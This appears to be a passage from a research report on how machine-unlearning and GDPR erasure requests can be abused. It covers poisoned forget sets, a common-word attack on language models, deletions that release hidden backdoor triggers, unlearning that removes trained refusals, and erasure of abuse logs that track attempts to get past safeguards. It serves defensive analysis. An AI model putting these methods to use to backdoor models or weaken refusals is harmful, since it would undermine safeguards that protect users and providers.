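The attacker did not need to know anything about the model or the unlearning method. The attack was weaker when the attacker had seen less of the training data, but accuracy still fell by at least 10 points when the attacker had seen only between 1% and 10% of it.

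The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. None of the four methods could use other people's data to repair the model, whereas a provider with a retain set could try to. Ma and colleagues also list their attack as ineffective against exact unlearning, which makes sense because a retrained model would still learn from the other 99.8% of the data. The GDPR also gives the attacker no right to have a synthetic picture of a truck erased, because it is not personal data, though a provider might offer that right in its terms of service.

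An attacker may not need to plant data in advance. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 training images and measured the effect of unlearning each set by gradient ascent. The model's error rate on the remaining data was 3.8% after unlearning a typical set and 30.9% after unlearning the worst one. This attacker could choose from the entire training set, but Clara Weiss has only her forty posts, and a dishonest person in her position would also have to work out which of them did the most damage.

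### Common words

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models that a provider could easily miss. The requester supplies the text to be forgotten but does not control the unlearning method. Before sending the text, the requester rewords about a third of it to include polite or connecting words such as "please" and "then". After unlearning, the model does badly on any question that contains those words, whatever the subject.

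The attack exploits the way gradient ascent treats a sentence. For a text made up of the words x_1 to x_T, it pushes down the sum

log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_T | x_1, …, x_(T−1))

Each term in the formula is the log probability of a word given all the words before it. Take the sentence "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988". To make "Watermelon" less likely, the procedure has to change how the model continues the ordinary words "The author of". The formula does not separate the words that carry the private information from the rest. The model can therefore learn to treat common words as a signal to respond as if it lacked the information, and the signal grows stronger the more often those words appear in the forget set. A retain loss may not correct this, because the retain set need not contain the same words.

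Ren and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The results below are for deleting 10% of the benchmark. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order, so 1 is perfect. "Trained ignorance" means teaching the model to reply that it does not know.

| Model and unlearning method | Ordinary questions: honest request → attack | Questions with the chosen words: honest request → attack |
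|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.68 → 0.16 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.22 |
| Llama, trained ignorance | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.16 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.43 → 0.38 | 0.41 → 0.06 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.01 |
| Mistral, trained ignorance | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.19 |

On ordinary questions, Llama did slightly better after the malicious request than after the honest one. A provider whose test questions did not include the word "please" would miss the damage, while customers who used the word got useless answers. Deleting 5% of the benchmark did less damage. With NPO, Llama's score on the affected questions fell from 0.74 to 0.55. Ren and colleagues report the same pattern on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people.

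The paper also proposes a remedy: training the model to answer normal questions correctly even when text from the forget set appears beside them. In the first row of the table, this raised the score under attack from 0.16 to 0.68, about the same as after an honest request. On Mistral, it raised the score only from 0.06 to 0.22.

The attack depends on the provider using the requester's wording. If the provider used its own copy of the text instead, the words an attacker added would never reach the model. A weaker version of the problem would remain, because words from a forget set can disrupt a model's answers to unrelated questions even without an attacker, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes.

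### Wrong answers with convincing reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, which lets a user check whether the conclusion follows. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for deletion requests that would corrupt both the reasoning and the answer. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and picked 20 test examples that each model had got right. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's new answer was wrong and another AI model judged that the reasoning supported it.

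In one version of the attack, the attacker selects unaltered training records, and in another, the attacker adds a short string of text to each record. Chen and colleagues report that their attacks reliably manipulated both reasoning and answers, and that adding text generally worked better. Unaltered records are harder to screen out, but that version assumes that the attacker knows the model and its training data and can request deletion of the records whose removal does the most harm. Without that knowledge, the attacker prepares the request on a similar model with similar data. The records then come from outside the real training set, so a membership check should catch them.

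### Names alone

Li and colleagues gave their attacker the least control. The attacker submits only names and relies on overlaps inside the model to damage the model's performance on a different subject.

The researchers questioned the models before and after unlearning, and had another AI model mark each answer from 0 to 1. On average, scores for the target subjects fell by 0.331, compared with 0.082 for unrelated subjects. Requests of the same size with randomly chosen names lowered the targets' scores by only 0.052, so the choice of names evidently mattered. In the worst case, Llama's score on questions about certain demographic groups dropped from 0.850 to 0.281.

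An attacker who cannot see inside the model can look for overlaps in a smaller model from the same family. When the researchers used a model with 3 billion weights to attack one with 7 billion, the damage fell to between 0.090 and 0.168. Using a model from the same family with 14 billion weights was sometimes as effective as direct access. Providers that publish smaller versions of their commercial models may therefore make this attack easier.

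An attacker would have most difficulty getting permission to make the requests. Li and colleagues let their attacker choose from up to 100,000 people, places and things in a public knowledge base, whereas the GDPR entitles people to erase only data about themselves. One person's name might do some damage if it overlapped with the right subject. In the tests on demographic groups, one name lowered Llama's score by 0.117 on average, while sixteen names lowered it by 0.417. To get the larger effect, an attacker would need accomplices, false identities or a provider that lets anyone request the removal of anything.

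### Floods of requests

An attacker could also send so many requests that the resulting changes degrade the model. Xu and colleagues list this among the threats to unlearning and compare it to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic. Their experiment used ordinary requests rather than a malicious flood, but it shows how severe the damage can be.

After researchers used plain gradient ascent to carry out 300 deletion requests, Llama-3-8B scored 24.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. A reference model that had never learned the deleted material scored 66.0%. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B scored 0% after the deletions and the reference model scored 58.8%.

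Better unlearning methods did much less damage. Llama scored 61.2% on MMLU after NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, and 65.6% after Xu and colleagues' own method. A flood of deletion requests is therefore mostly a danger to a provider that uses a crude method and handles requests one at a time, and honest requests would eventually ruin that provider's model anyway.

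A different attack is meant to raise the provider's costs. Some systems handle deletions with quick approximate changes until the accumulated error passes a limit, and then retrain in full. Liu and colleagues describe a "slow-down attack" in which someone plants training data chosen so that deleting it reaches this limit as fast as possible. The model stays accurate, but the provider pays for retraining much more often.

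### Deletions that release hidden behaviour

A planted dormant behaviour appears once the provider deletes the records that masked it. Let H be everyone else's data, P the records that teach the unwanted behaviour, and C the records that mask it. The provider first trains on all three:

Train(H ∪ P ∪ C) → the behaviour stays dormant

The attacker then asks for C to be deleted. If the provider retrains from scratch without C, it gets

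Train(H ∪ P) → the behaviour appears

Exact unlearning promises to reproduce this second model, so it releases the behaviour by working correctly.

In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (July 2026) measured how well such an attack works on image classifiers under fairly strict limits on the attacker. Every image the attacker contributed kept its correct label, which makes the images harder to spot than the mislabelled ones in many earlier studies. The attacker could also request the deletion only of images they had submitted. As its hidden behaviour, the model was supposed to put any picture containing a faint pattern, the trigger, in a category the attacker chose.

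The images used to train the behaviour made up 1% of the training set, and the masking images made up 3%. For CIFAR-10, the attacker asked the provider to delete 250 of the masking images.

| Unlearning method | Trigger works: before → after deletion | Accuracy on normal images: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SISA (exact) | 8.9% → 89.0% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
| PUMA (approximate) | 13.7% → 87.0% | 93.4% → 80.8% |
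| First-order (approximate) | 12.7% → 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% |

Exact unlearning made the attack harder to notice. The approximate methods lowered the model's accuracy by at least 10 points, which should alarm any provider that tests its model, although Zhao and colleagues found a similar loss when they deleted the same number of clean images. With SISA, an exact method, the model lost only 0.6 points, while the trigger went from rarely working to working nine times in ten. On ten categories of ImageNet photographs, unlearning with SISA raised the trigger's success rate from 10.7% to 80.3% and again left normal accuracy almost unchanged.

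The attacker didn't need access to the real model or its unlearning method, and developed the attack on a substitute model. The attack generally still worked when the substitute had a different architecture or used a different unlearning method. Even in the best case, the trigger already worked on about one picture in eleven before any deletion, so the masking images didn't hide it completely. It worked more often when the attacker supplied fewer masking images. With half as many masking images as harmful ones, the trigger worked 35% of the time before deletion, which would give a careful tester a good chance of finding it.

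### How far the results carry over to real services

Whether any of these attacks would work on a commercial chatbot depends on how its provider handles deletion requests. The table's entries on exact retraining are based partly on reasoning about the attacks, because most of the studies did not test exact retraining.

| What the requester submits | Must the provider use the requester's copy? | Must the attacker plant data before training? | Would exact retraining prevent the damage? |
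|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or outside images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Condensed images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text with extra common words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names of overlapping subjects | No | No | Probably |
| A flood of ordinary requests | No | No | Yes, at great expense |
| Records that mask a dormant behaviour | No | Yes | No |

Published methods for language models usually let the requester supply the forget set, as *From Anchors to Supervision* notes, but real services don't have to. None of the attacks in the table would work through OpenAI's removal form unless the company privately changes its models' weights in response to requests. In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the risk low for much the same reason.

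Most of the dramatic results come from small image classifiers. A collapse to 3.6% accuracy is also the easiest kind of damage to deal with, because a provider that tested the edited model would discard it and keep the old one, losing only the work put into the edit. Attacks that leave ordinary test scores intact are more worrying. They include the common-word attack on language models and the release of dormant behaviour, which Zhao and colleagues demonstrated only on image classifiers.

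The language models in these attack experiments had about 1.5 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models are likely to have. It would be risky to assume that larger models are either more or less vulnerable, because the attacks affected even models of similar size differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, target scores fell by 0.33 to 0.57 on Llama and by 0.15 to 0.36 on Qwen.

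Planting enough data should be harder when the training set is larger. Zhao and colleagues' attacker supplied 4% of the training set, which is feasible against a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer records but hardly against one that trains on much of the public web. The study does not establish whether a much smaller share would be enough. A company that fine-tunes on its own customers' data is also more exposed because it knows whose record is whose, can realistically retrain, and may have promised to delete records on request. By complying fully and promptly, such a company could complete the attack.

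Most of these experiments measured damage by accuracy or factual knowledge, but a model can keep both while becoming more likely to answer harmful requests.

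## Can deletion requests weaken a model's safeguards?

Deletion requests can weaken some safeguards, at least in simulations. Trained refusals and resistance to manipulated inputs depend on a model's weights, so changing the weights to delete data can damage these safeguards. The laboratory evidence is strongest for refusals. Abuse records are stored in ordinary databases, so a banned user can ask a provider to delete them, and the provider can do so without machine unlearning. The legal claim to deletion is clearest for these records.

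### Trained refusals

Teaching a model to refuse harmful instructions does not remove what it learned earlier. A model trained on chemistry textbooks still knows the chemistry after it learns to decline questions about explosives. The extra training only makes a refusal more likely than an answer. If a later change to the weights makes refusals less likely again, the model can give the answer it would have given before. Unlearning changes the weights, so it can make a model more dangerous without teaching it anything new.

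Yu and colleagues deliberately used unlearning to remove refusals from language models, and decided not to release the weakened models. In simulations published in 2025, Song and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST found that unlearning requests raised a small open model's share of harmful answers on one test from 7.3% to as much as 67.0%. The model's average score for general ability fell only from 55.3 to 53.9.

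The test has 300 harmful instructions, and another AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe. This method can overstate the danger because the judge could label gibberish as unsafe, and some models edited with gradient ascent answered most of the harmful instructions with gibberish. Song and colleagues left those cases out when they compared methods. The 67.0% figure comes from negative preference optimisation (NPO), which did not have this problem.

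The two open models in the study were small, with 3 and 3.8 billion weights. The researchers used an imaginary provider and ran the unlearning themselves, so the result indicates what could happen if a company edited its weights this way, not that any company does. The requester also had no evident legal right to the text in the requests, so a provider that required a valid claim would have had grounds to refuse them.

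The effect was much smaller on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where GPT-4o's score rose from 7.7% to 17.0%. Song and colleagues think this is mainly because OpenAI runs further checks while the model is in use, and partly because the service lets customers adjust only a few training settings. If they are right about the checks, safeguards outside the weights caught much of what the weakened refusals let through.

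Deleting a chat with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, should not expose Claude's refusals to this risk. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company excludes deleted chats from future training but does not remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs already under way. That policy covers users' own chats, so a request about a scraped blog like Clara Weiss's could be handled differently.

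### Can honest requests weaken refusals by accident?

Nobody appears to have measured whether removing data in response to ordinary privacy or copyright requests makes a language model refuse less often. A few non-exhaustive searches of research papers in December 2026 found no study that counted refusals before and after such a removal.

One reason may be that the usual benchmarks do not measure refusals. *EvoMU* (2026) describes two of them: TOFU, which uses invented authors, and MUSE, which tests whether a model can forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. In the Harry Potter test, the model should stop reproducing the novels but still answer questions about related material from a fan website. These benchmarks measure what the model has forgotten, what it still leaks and how useful it remains. A method could score well on these measures and still leave the model more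 likely to help with harmful requests.

Evidence from fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, is mixed. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless data made a model less safe. But when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless data through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score barely changed, which they attribute to OpenAI's checks. The result might differ for a provider without such checks.

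Unlearning can have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tested whether models stay honest after unlearning, which includes recognising and admitting what they no longer know. Every existing method it tested fell short in at least one respect. However, the experiments removed hazardous knowledge rather than private data and did not count refusals.

Repeated removals are probably riskier than any single one. Xu and colleagues found that damage to a model's knowledge and mathematical ability built up over hundreds of requests, and refusals depend on the same weights. It is not known whether refusals fade before or after mathematical ability. If they fade after it, an ordinary performance test would give the provider some warning.

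It would not be hard to measure whether erasure requests weaken a model's refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment that removes refusals on one subject, such as cybersecurity, from two models with about 7 billion weights each, then counts refusals on other subjects. A researcher could replace the first step with a batch of ordinary erasure requests and keep the rest of the design.

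### Resistance to manipulated inputs

There is direct evidence that deleting data can accidentally harm image classifiers. Someone can make a classifier miscategorize a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Developers counter this by training the classifier on pictures altered in this way, a method called adversarial training. The resulting resistance depends heavily on the training data, so deleting data can weaken it.

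In *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to remove 2% to 10% of the training data from adversarially trained classifiers. The classifiers became substantially easier to fool with three standard attacks, even though the researchers chose the deleted data at random.

The researchers took pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly and chose training images to delete that would expose each picture to attack. On CIFAR-10, unlearning 100 chosen images per picture let two standard attacks succeed about 88% of the time, far more often than after unlearning 100 random images.

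Retraining would not necessarily help. When the researchers used SISA, which retrains the affected part of the system without the deleted data, one attack still succeeded about 66% of the time after 50 deletions. Adversarial training is less effective around a picture once similar examples are gone, so deleting them properly leaves the same weakness.

The study gave its attacker more freedom than a real requester would have. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the classifier's weights and could request the deletion of any training image, whereas the GDPR lets people request the deletion only of their own personal data. In another test, the attacker could not see the weights and prepared the deletions and altered pictures on a substitute model. This raised the success rate against one target from 61% to 96%, but that target had not been adversarially trained.

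Even legitimate deletion requests may weaken a safeguard. Suppose a firm trains a face-recognition door lock on its customers' photographs, and over a few years a tenth of those customers leave and ask for erasure. Deleting their data may make the lock easier to fool. Chatbots face a comparable threat from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but Zhao and colleagues tested only image classifiers and other small models.

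### Filters and separate classifiers

Changing the main model's weights doesn't change a separate output filter, but an erasure request can cover the filter's contents. A filter that blocks details about a person has to store some of those details, such as a name. If Weiss asked a provider to erase everything about her and it took her literally, it would also delete the entry that keeps her illness out of the chatbot's answers. A sensible provider would explain this and ask what she wants. Someone else could exploit the same mistake only by posing as her, and this would harm her privacy but leave the filter's other entries intact.

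A separate misuse classifier is more exposed to deletion requests, because it learns from examples and some of those may be real users' chats. Anthropic told users in an old version of a help page that it might use flagged conversations to train models for its trust and safety team. Users could ask for their chats to be removed from such a training set. The request would extend to the classifier's weights only if they contained personal data. A provider should find it easier to show that a classifier is anonymous than that a chatbot is, because people can extract much less from a system that returns only a score.

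Deleting one person's chats from thousands of training examples would rarely affect the classifier. But people whom the provider has caught misusing its model have the most reason to request deletion, and their chats are its best examples of real misuse. If enough of them succeeded, the next version of the classifier would learn from fewer real attacks. This is an inference from how classifiers learn, not an experimental result. The provider could replace the lost examples with invented ones, though these might not capture the tricks that real users try.

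### Abuse records

Logs are a safeguard because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times to find a version that gets past the safeguards. If that person could have the logs erased after every few attempts, the pattern would disappear without any change to the model.

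For this reason, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had not stored before. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as one of these models and describes a temporary exemption for some customers.

Other retention periods depend on the service and on whether something has raised suspicion. Google (2025) told users of its Gemini chatbot that it keeps chats seen by human reviewers even if users delete their activity. OpenAI keeps logs to monitor abuse of its service for software developers. These logs can include its classifiers' results as well as the text.

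| Service | What the provider keeps | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer accounts (Anthropic) | Text of flagged chats | Up to 2 years |
| Claude, consumer accounts (Anthropic) | Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Claude's most capable models (Anthropic) | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days by default |
| ChatGPT in Europe (OpenAI) | Content or accounts banned for breaking the rules | No fixed period |
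| Developer service (OpenAI) | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Gemini (Google, wording of March 2025) | Chats seen by human reviewers | Up to 3 years |

Anthropic keeps scores longer than chats, which makes some sense because a score reveals less about a person. But a score can outlast the text by up to five years, so if someone disputed a ban in the third year, nobody might be able to check the score against the original conversation. Google says it keeps reviewed chats separate from the user's account, so it may be unable to tell whose they are. That would give it a reason to decline an erasure request, but it would also make those chats of little use for enforcing a ban. Google has another means of protection, since Google (2026) says that it uses chats to help protect the public, with help from human reviewers, even when a user has switched off the setting that saves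 activity.

### Can a banned user have the record erased?

Suppose a provider bans a man who repeatedly asked for help with writing malware, and he then asks it to erase everything it holds about him. The provider could probably keep the core of the record because it still needs that information to enforce the ban and perhaps to deal with legal claims. OpenAI, for example, cites a legal obligation as its basis for keeping information about accounts that break its rules, or legitimate interests where there is no such obligation. The exception for legal claims would apply if he disputed the ban or if a victim of the malware might sue, but only while such a claim remained realistic.

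Neither argument justifies keeping all the data in his account. The provider needs something like an email address or phone number to recognise him and the chats that broke the rules to defend the ban, but it does not need his questions about cooking. The balance would also tip towards erasure if the ban rested on a single ambiguous message from years ago.

Published complaints about the dating app Tinder ended similarly. In one, described in the *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2024) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, a suspended user asked for erasure, and Tinder's operator replied that it had legal reasons to keep some of the data. The user complained to the French authority, which passed the case to the Commission. The operator then reviewed the suspension and upheld it because of the nature of the violation. It gave a date for deleting most of the data and said it would keep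 the rest for longer. The user did not respond, so the Commission treated the complaint as withdrawn.

In another case, Tinder expressly relied on the GDPR's exception for legal claims, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Cross-border Complaints*. These cases either ended in settlements or show only what Tinder argued, so they do not establish whether the law allows a company to keep such records, or for how long.

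An erasure request can also lead a platform to reconsider the ban itself. In the same collection, the Data Protection Commission describes a Greek user who complained that Tinder had not properly handled a request. Tinder offered a fresh review and lifted the ban. The Data Protection Commission (2026) also published a case in which a user proved that they were over 18, and the platform lifted their ban and then deleted most of their data. A dishonest user could try to get a review in the same way, hoping for a lenient reviewer. But a review can also confirm the ban, as it did in the French case, and without a review a wrongly banned person may have no way to clear their name.

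A provider that refused every erasure request from banned users would be keeping false accusations against thousands of people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. This does not mean that a tenth of all bans were wrong, because people who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case.

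Before asking for erasure, a banned user can use the GDPR's right of access to find out what the provider has kept. In 2026, Ireland's regulator fined Tinder's operator €11 million in a case about this right. The company's tool for downloading personal data had left some of it out without telling users, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026). The published summary contains no finding about keeping ban records. The company is challenging the fine, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

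A provider can also reduce the conflict by holding less data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes a system for business customers that looks for misuse across related requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The text stays either on customer-controlled infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only an alert with a category and a severity, so it would have little to erase. But the system then depends on text that the customer controls, and a customer who intends misuse would have a motive to delete it. The announcement does not explain how OpenAI would prevent that.

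## What should a provider check before acting on a request?

Before changing anything, a provider can check who is asking, whether the data concerns that person and was in the training set, whether the request is abusive, and whether the data looks likely to harm the model. Each check has legal limits, because a provider that demands too much proof or refuses too readily can break the GDPR. The most useful precaution is probably for the provider to use whatever the requester sends only to find its own copy of the data. Guesses about a requester's motives, or about how the data might affect the model, will seldom justify a refusal by themselves.

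### Who is asking?

Article 12(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to make it easy for people to use their rights. Under Article 12(6), the controller may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who the requester is. Article 11 generally lets it decline the request if it can show that it cannot identify the person.

The regulation does not list acceptable forms of proof, but asking everyone for a passport would be risky. The Dutch data protection authority fined the media company DPG for requiring a copy of people's identity documents before it would show them their data or delete it. An article on Mondaq puts that fine at €525,000 and mentions a Spanish one of €240,000, also for demanding too much identification. ComplyCloud, a compliance company, suggests a less intrusive method, either checking a customer number against a name and address or sending an email. Timelex's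 *All you need to know about the right of access* summarises EDPB advice that even a controller with a good reason to see an identity card should delete its copy immediately afterwards and just note that it checked the card.

Researchers have tested identity checks with false access requests, which ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about someone else. For *GDPArrrrr* (2019), Pavur and Knerr sent such requests to about 150 organisations. Knerr agreed to play the victim, and the requests came from a new email account in her name. The first requests contained only details a stranger could find or guess, such as her phone number. Later requests added what earlier replies had revealed.

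Just over half of the organisations held data about Knerr. Around a quarter of those released sensitive information without verifying the request, and one of them disclosed her US Social Security number. Another 15% asked for proof that would have been easy to steal or forge. About 40% asked for something the impostor could not have supplied, although some organisations relaxed this requirement under pressure. For example, a rail company asked for a passport copy but then accepted a postmarked envelope.

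About 3% of the organisations, only two or three, misread the letter as a deletion request and removed Knerr's account without further checks. A stranger therefore got someone else's data erased without asking for it.

In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*, Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019) impersonated two of their co-authors to 55 organisations, and 15 handed over personal data. All 15 processed requests by hand. None of the 14 organisations that required a website login released anything to the impostors.

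The researchers told each vulnerable organisation what had gone wrong. Two years later, Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022) reported in *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR ‘Right Of Access’ Policies* that 53% of the vulnerable organisations they re-examined had not fixed the problem. The researchers also considered copies of identity cards unsafe, because people often black out most of the card for privacy, which makes forgery easier, and organisations generally have no tools for detecting an altered scan.

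These experiments are several years old and did not focus on AI companies. Pavur and Knerr found that the largest organisations tended to do well, while non-profits and mid-sized organisations accounted for around 70% of the mishandled requests, so the results are more worrying for a mid-sized firm that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records than for a company like OpenAI.

A login is the best-supported check, but it is no use for someone like Clara Weiss, who may never have had an account with the provider that scraped her blog. Cormack (2022) points out in *Comments on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* that some controllers have had no earlier contact with the people whose data they hold. For scraped pages, a provider could ask the requester to prove control of the site, for instance by posting a short code on it.

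| Proof of identity | How an impostor might get past it | Would it work for Weiss? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to an account | Steal the password, or persuade staff to skip the login | Only if she has an account |
| Replying from a known email address | Take over the inbox | Only if the blog gives her address |
| Copy of an identity card | Alter a scan | It supports her name, but does not link her to the blog |
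| Details that only she should know | Collect them from other organisations | Poorly, because the provider knows little about her |
| Posting a code on the blog | Take over the site, or buy its address after it expires | Yes, while she still controls it |

Governments can defeat even a careful document check. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) warns that a state can forge official documents and use access requests to spy on dissidents. The state could use the same forged documents to have a dissident's writing erased.

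An identity check makes it harder to carry out attacks that need many names, such as the more damaging ones in Li and colleagues' experiments. It does not stop a saboteur who uses their own name and data.

### Is the data theirs, and did the provider train on it?

Article 17 covers personal data "concerning" the requester, whoever wrote it. Weiss can therefore ask the provider to erase a former colleague's post about her illness, but not the rest of that colleague's website. The provider has to work out which passages are about her.

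A name alone is an unreliable way to match a requester to a text. In the 2019 study by Di Martino and colleagues, some organisations included other people's data in their replies because the names were similar or identical. The same mistake with an erasure request would delete a stranger's data, so a provider should look for a second detail that links the requester to the text, such as a home town or an employer.

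The GDPR does not mention checking whether data was used to train a model, but a provider cannot erase data it never had. It can reasonably decline to change a model over material that was not in the training set, though it still has to answer the request. Even recent research assumes that the data was in the training set. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a provider has unlearned something, but defines the forget set, the data to be unlearned, as part of the training data.

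With exact matching, a provider would reject Weiss's posts because of a corrected typo. Near-duplicate matching allows small differences. The provider measures the distance between the submitted item and the closest item in its records, and accepts the submission if that distance is below a chosen threshold.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images. For honest requests, they resaved the images as JPEGs, which slightly degrades them. For malicious requests, they used altered images from their own attack. They then tried four image hashes, which give similar pictures similar fingerprints, and LPIPS, which compares pictures using a neural network.

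Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious image is further from its original than a randomly chosen honest copy is. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most methods scored above 0.7 when the attacker could change the images freely. When the attacker kept the changes small, scores often fell well below 0.5, meaning the malicious images tended to be closer to their originals than the honest copies were. In those cases, a threshold loose enough to accept the honest copies would also accept most of the malicious images. LPIPS went from one of the best methods to the worst.

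Text can have the same problem. A common way to compare two texts is to list every run of five consecutive words in each, then divide the number of runs they share by the number of different runs in both lists together. Suppose a blog post contains a sentence of 20 words, which has 16 such runs. Weiss corrects a misspelt word in the middle, while a saboteur inserts "please" there instead:

Weiss's correction: 11 shared runs / 21 different runs ≈ 0.52

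The saboteur's insertion: 12 shared runs / 21 different runs ≈ 0.57

The saboteur's version matches the original more closely than the correction does. The correction replaces a word, which breaks all five runs that contained it, while the insertion breaks only the four runs that crossed that point. This is a toy example, and a real system would compare whole posts, but no threshold on this measure would let a provider accept the correction and reject the insertion.

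The better solution is to use near-duplicate matching only to find the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that the provider search its training set for the closest match and unlearn that stored copy rather than the submitted text. This keeps the saboteur's "please" out of the unlearning, and Weiss's corrected typo no longer matters. It does not stop attacks that use genuine training data.

Even a loose check is useful because it keeps out unrelated material. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, an attacker who started from ten images of random dots lowered the model's accuracy on the retained data by up to 67 percentage points. The researchers expect the detection methods they tested would probably catch such attempts.

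#### If the provider no longer has the data

A provider that has deleted its training files but kept their hashes can still confirm that a requester's file exactly matches one of them. But it has no copy of its own to unlearn, so it must use the requester's file if it wants to change the model. In that case it should require an exact match, even though this will turn away some honest requesters. It can still offer them an output filter.

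Without files or hashes, the provider can only check by prompting the model. If the model reproduces a long passage of Weiss's blog word for word, the blog was almost certainly in the training data, either directly or through a copy. Failure to reproduce a passage tells the provider little, because the model may have trained on the blog without memorising it.

A provider would find it hard to justify keeping its whole training set just to vet future requests. Pavur and Knerr note that, according to the GDPR's recitals, controllers should not retain personal data solely to respond to potential requests. A provider may have another reason to keep the files, such as training its next model. Even then, it should finish matching the request to the files, and any unlearning that needs the stored copy, before deleting the requester's data from the training set.

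### Is the request abusive?

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a controller refuse, or charge a reasonable fee for, a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The controller has to prove that the request is either of these. The regulation gives repetition as the main example, and the European Commission illustrates it with someone who asks for the same data again a month after receiving it. A saboteur may need only one request, so it matters whether a first request can be excessive.

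The EU's Court of Justice decided that it can, in *Brillen Rottler* (case C-526/24) on 19 March 2026. A man living in Austria had subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for access to his personal data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He insisted that his request was genuine and claimed at least €1,000 in compensation for the refusal.

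*C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026), a legal blog's commentary, explains that the controller must prove two things. The first is objective: the request meets the formal conditions but does not serve the purpose of the right. The second is that the person intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it. In this case, the optician had to show that the man making the request wanted grounds for a compensation claim and had no interest in learning how it used his data.

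The CJEU's *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive* (2026), the court's press release, lists the circumstances to weigh:

- whether the person had to provide the data
- why they provided it
- how long they waited before making the request
- how they behaved

A record of similar requests to other companies can support a finding of abuse, but the controller needs other evidence as well.

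The court left the final decision to the judges in Arnsberg, who ruled for the optician on 1 July 2026. A&O Shearman's *Abusive DSARs after Brillen Rottler and the EDPB’s VRT/NOYB decision* describes the evidence that persuaded them. (A DSAR is a data subject access request.) The newsletter advertised discounts at local branches, and the online shop delivered only within Germany, so an Austrian resident had little use for either. The man had given his full name when an email address would have been enough. He also missed the hearing, which the court had ordered him to attend.

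#### From access to erasure

*Brillen Rottler* concerned an access request, so applying it to erasure is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because Article 12(5) uses the same words for every request under Articles 15 to 22, including erasure. The right to erasure exists to end the use of someone's data, so a provider would have to show that the request did not really serve this purpose and that the requester was trying to exploit the rules.

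The man who joined the mailing list is most like an attacker who plants material before training and later asks for its deletion. Both supply data voluntarily so that they can make a request about it. But the attacker's timing would look less suspicious, because months may pass between collecting a web page and releasing a model trained on it, so the provider would need other evidence, such as matching text from several linked accounts.

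A provider would find it much harder to refuse someone who asks it to delete genuine posts about their own life and also hopes to damage the model, because erasing those posts would still serve the purpose of the right. To refuse, the provider would have to prove that the privacy concern was a pretence, and it will rarely have evidence of that.

Someone who requests erasure to damage a model might also argue that they gained no advantage. A&O Shearman reads the judgment as covering an intention to cause harm, for example by running up the controller's costs. On that reading, it should also cover deliberate damage to a model, but no court appears to have decided this.

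A sudden wave of similar requests is weak evidence of abuse. In July 2026 the EDPB published a decision about noyb's complaint against the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The board found no abuse, even though the complaint was part of a coordinated project in which noyb used automated tools and chose its targets by fixed criteria. If a privacy group helped thousands of people send an AI company the same erasure request, the company could not dismiss them all as an attack.

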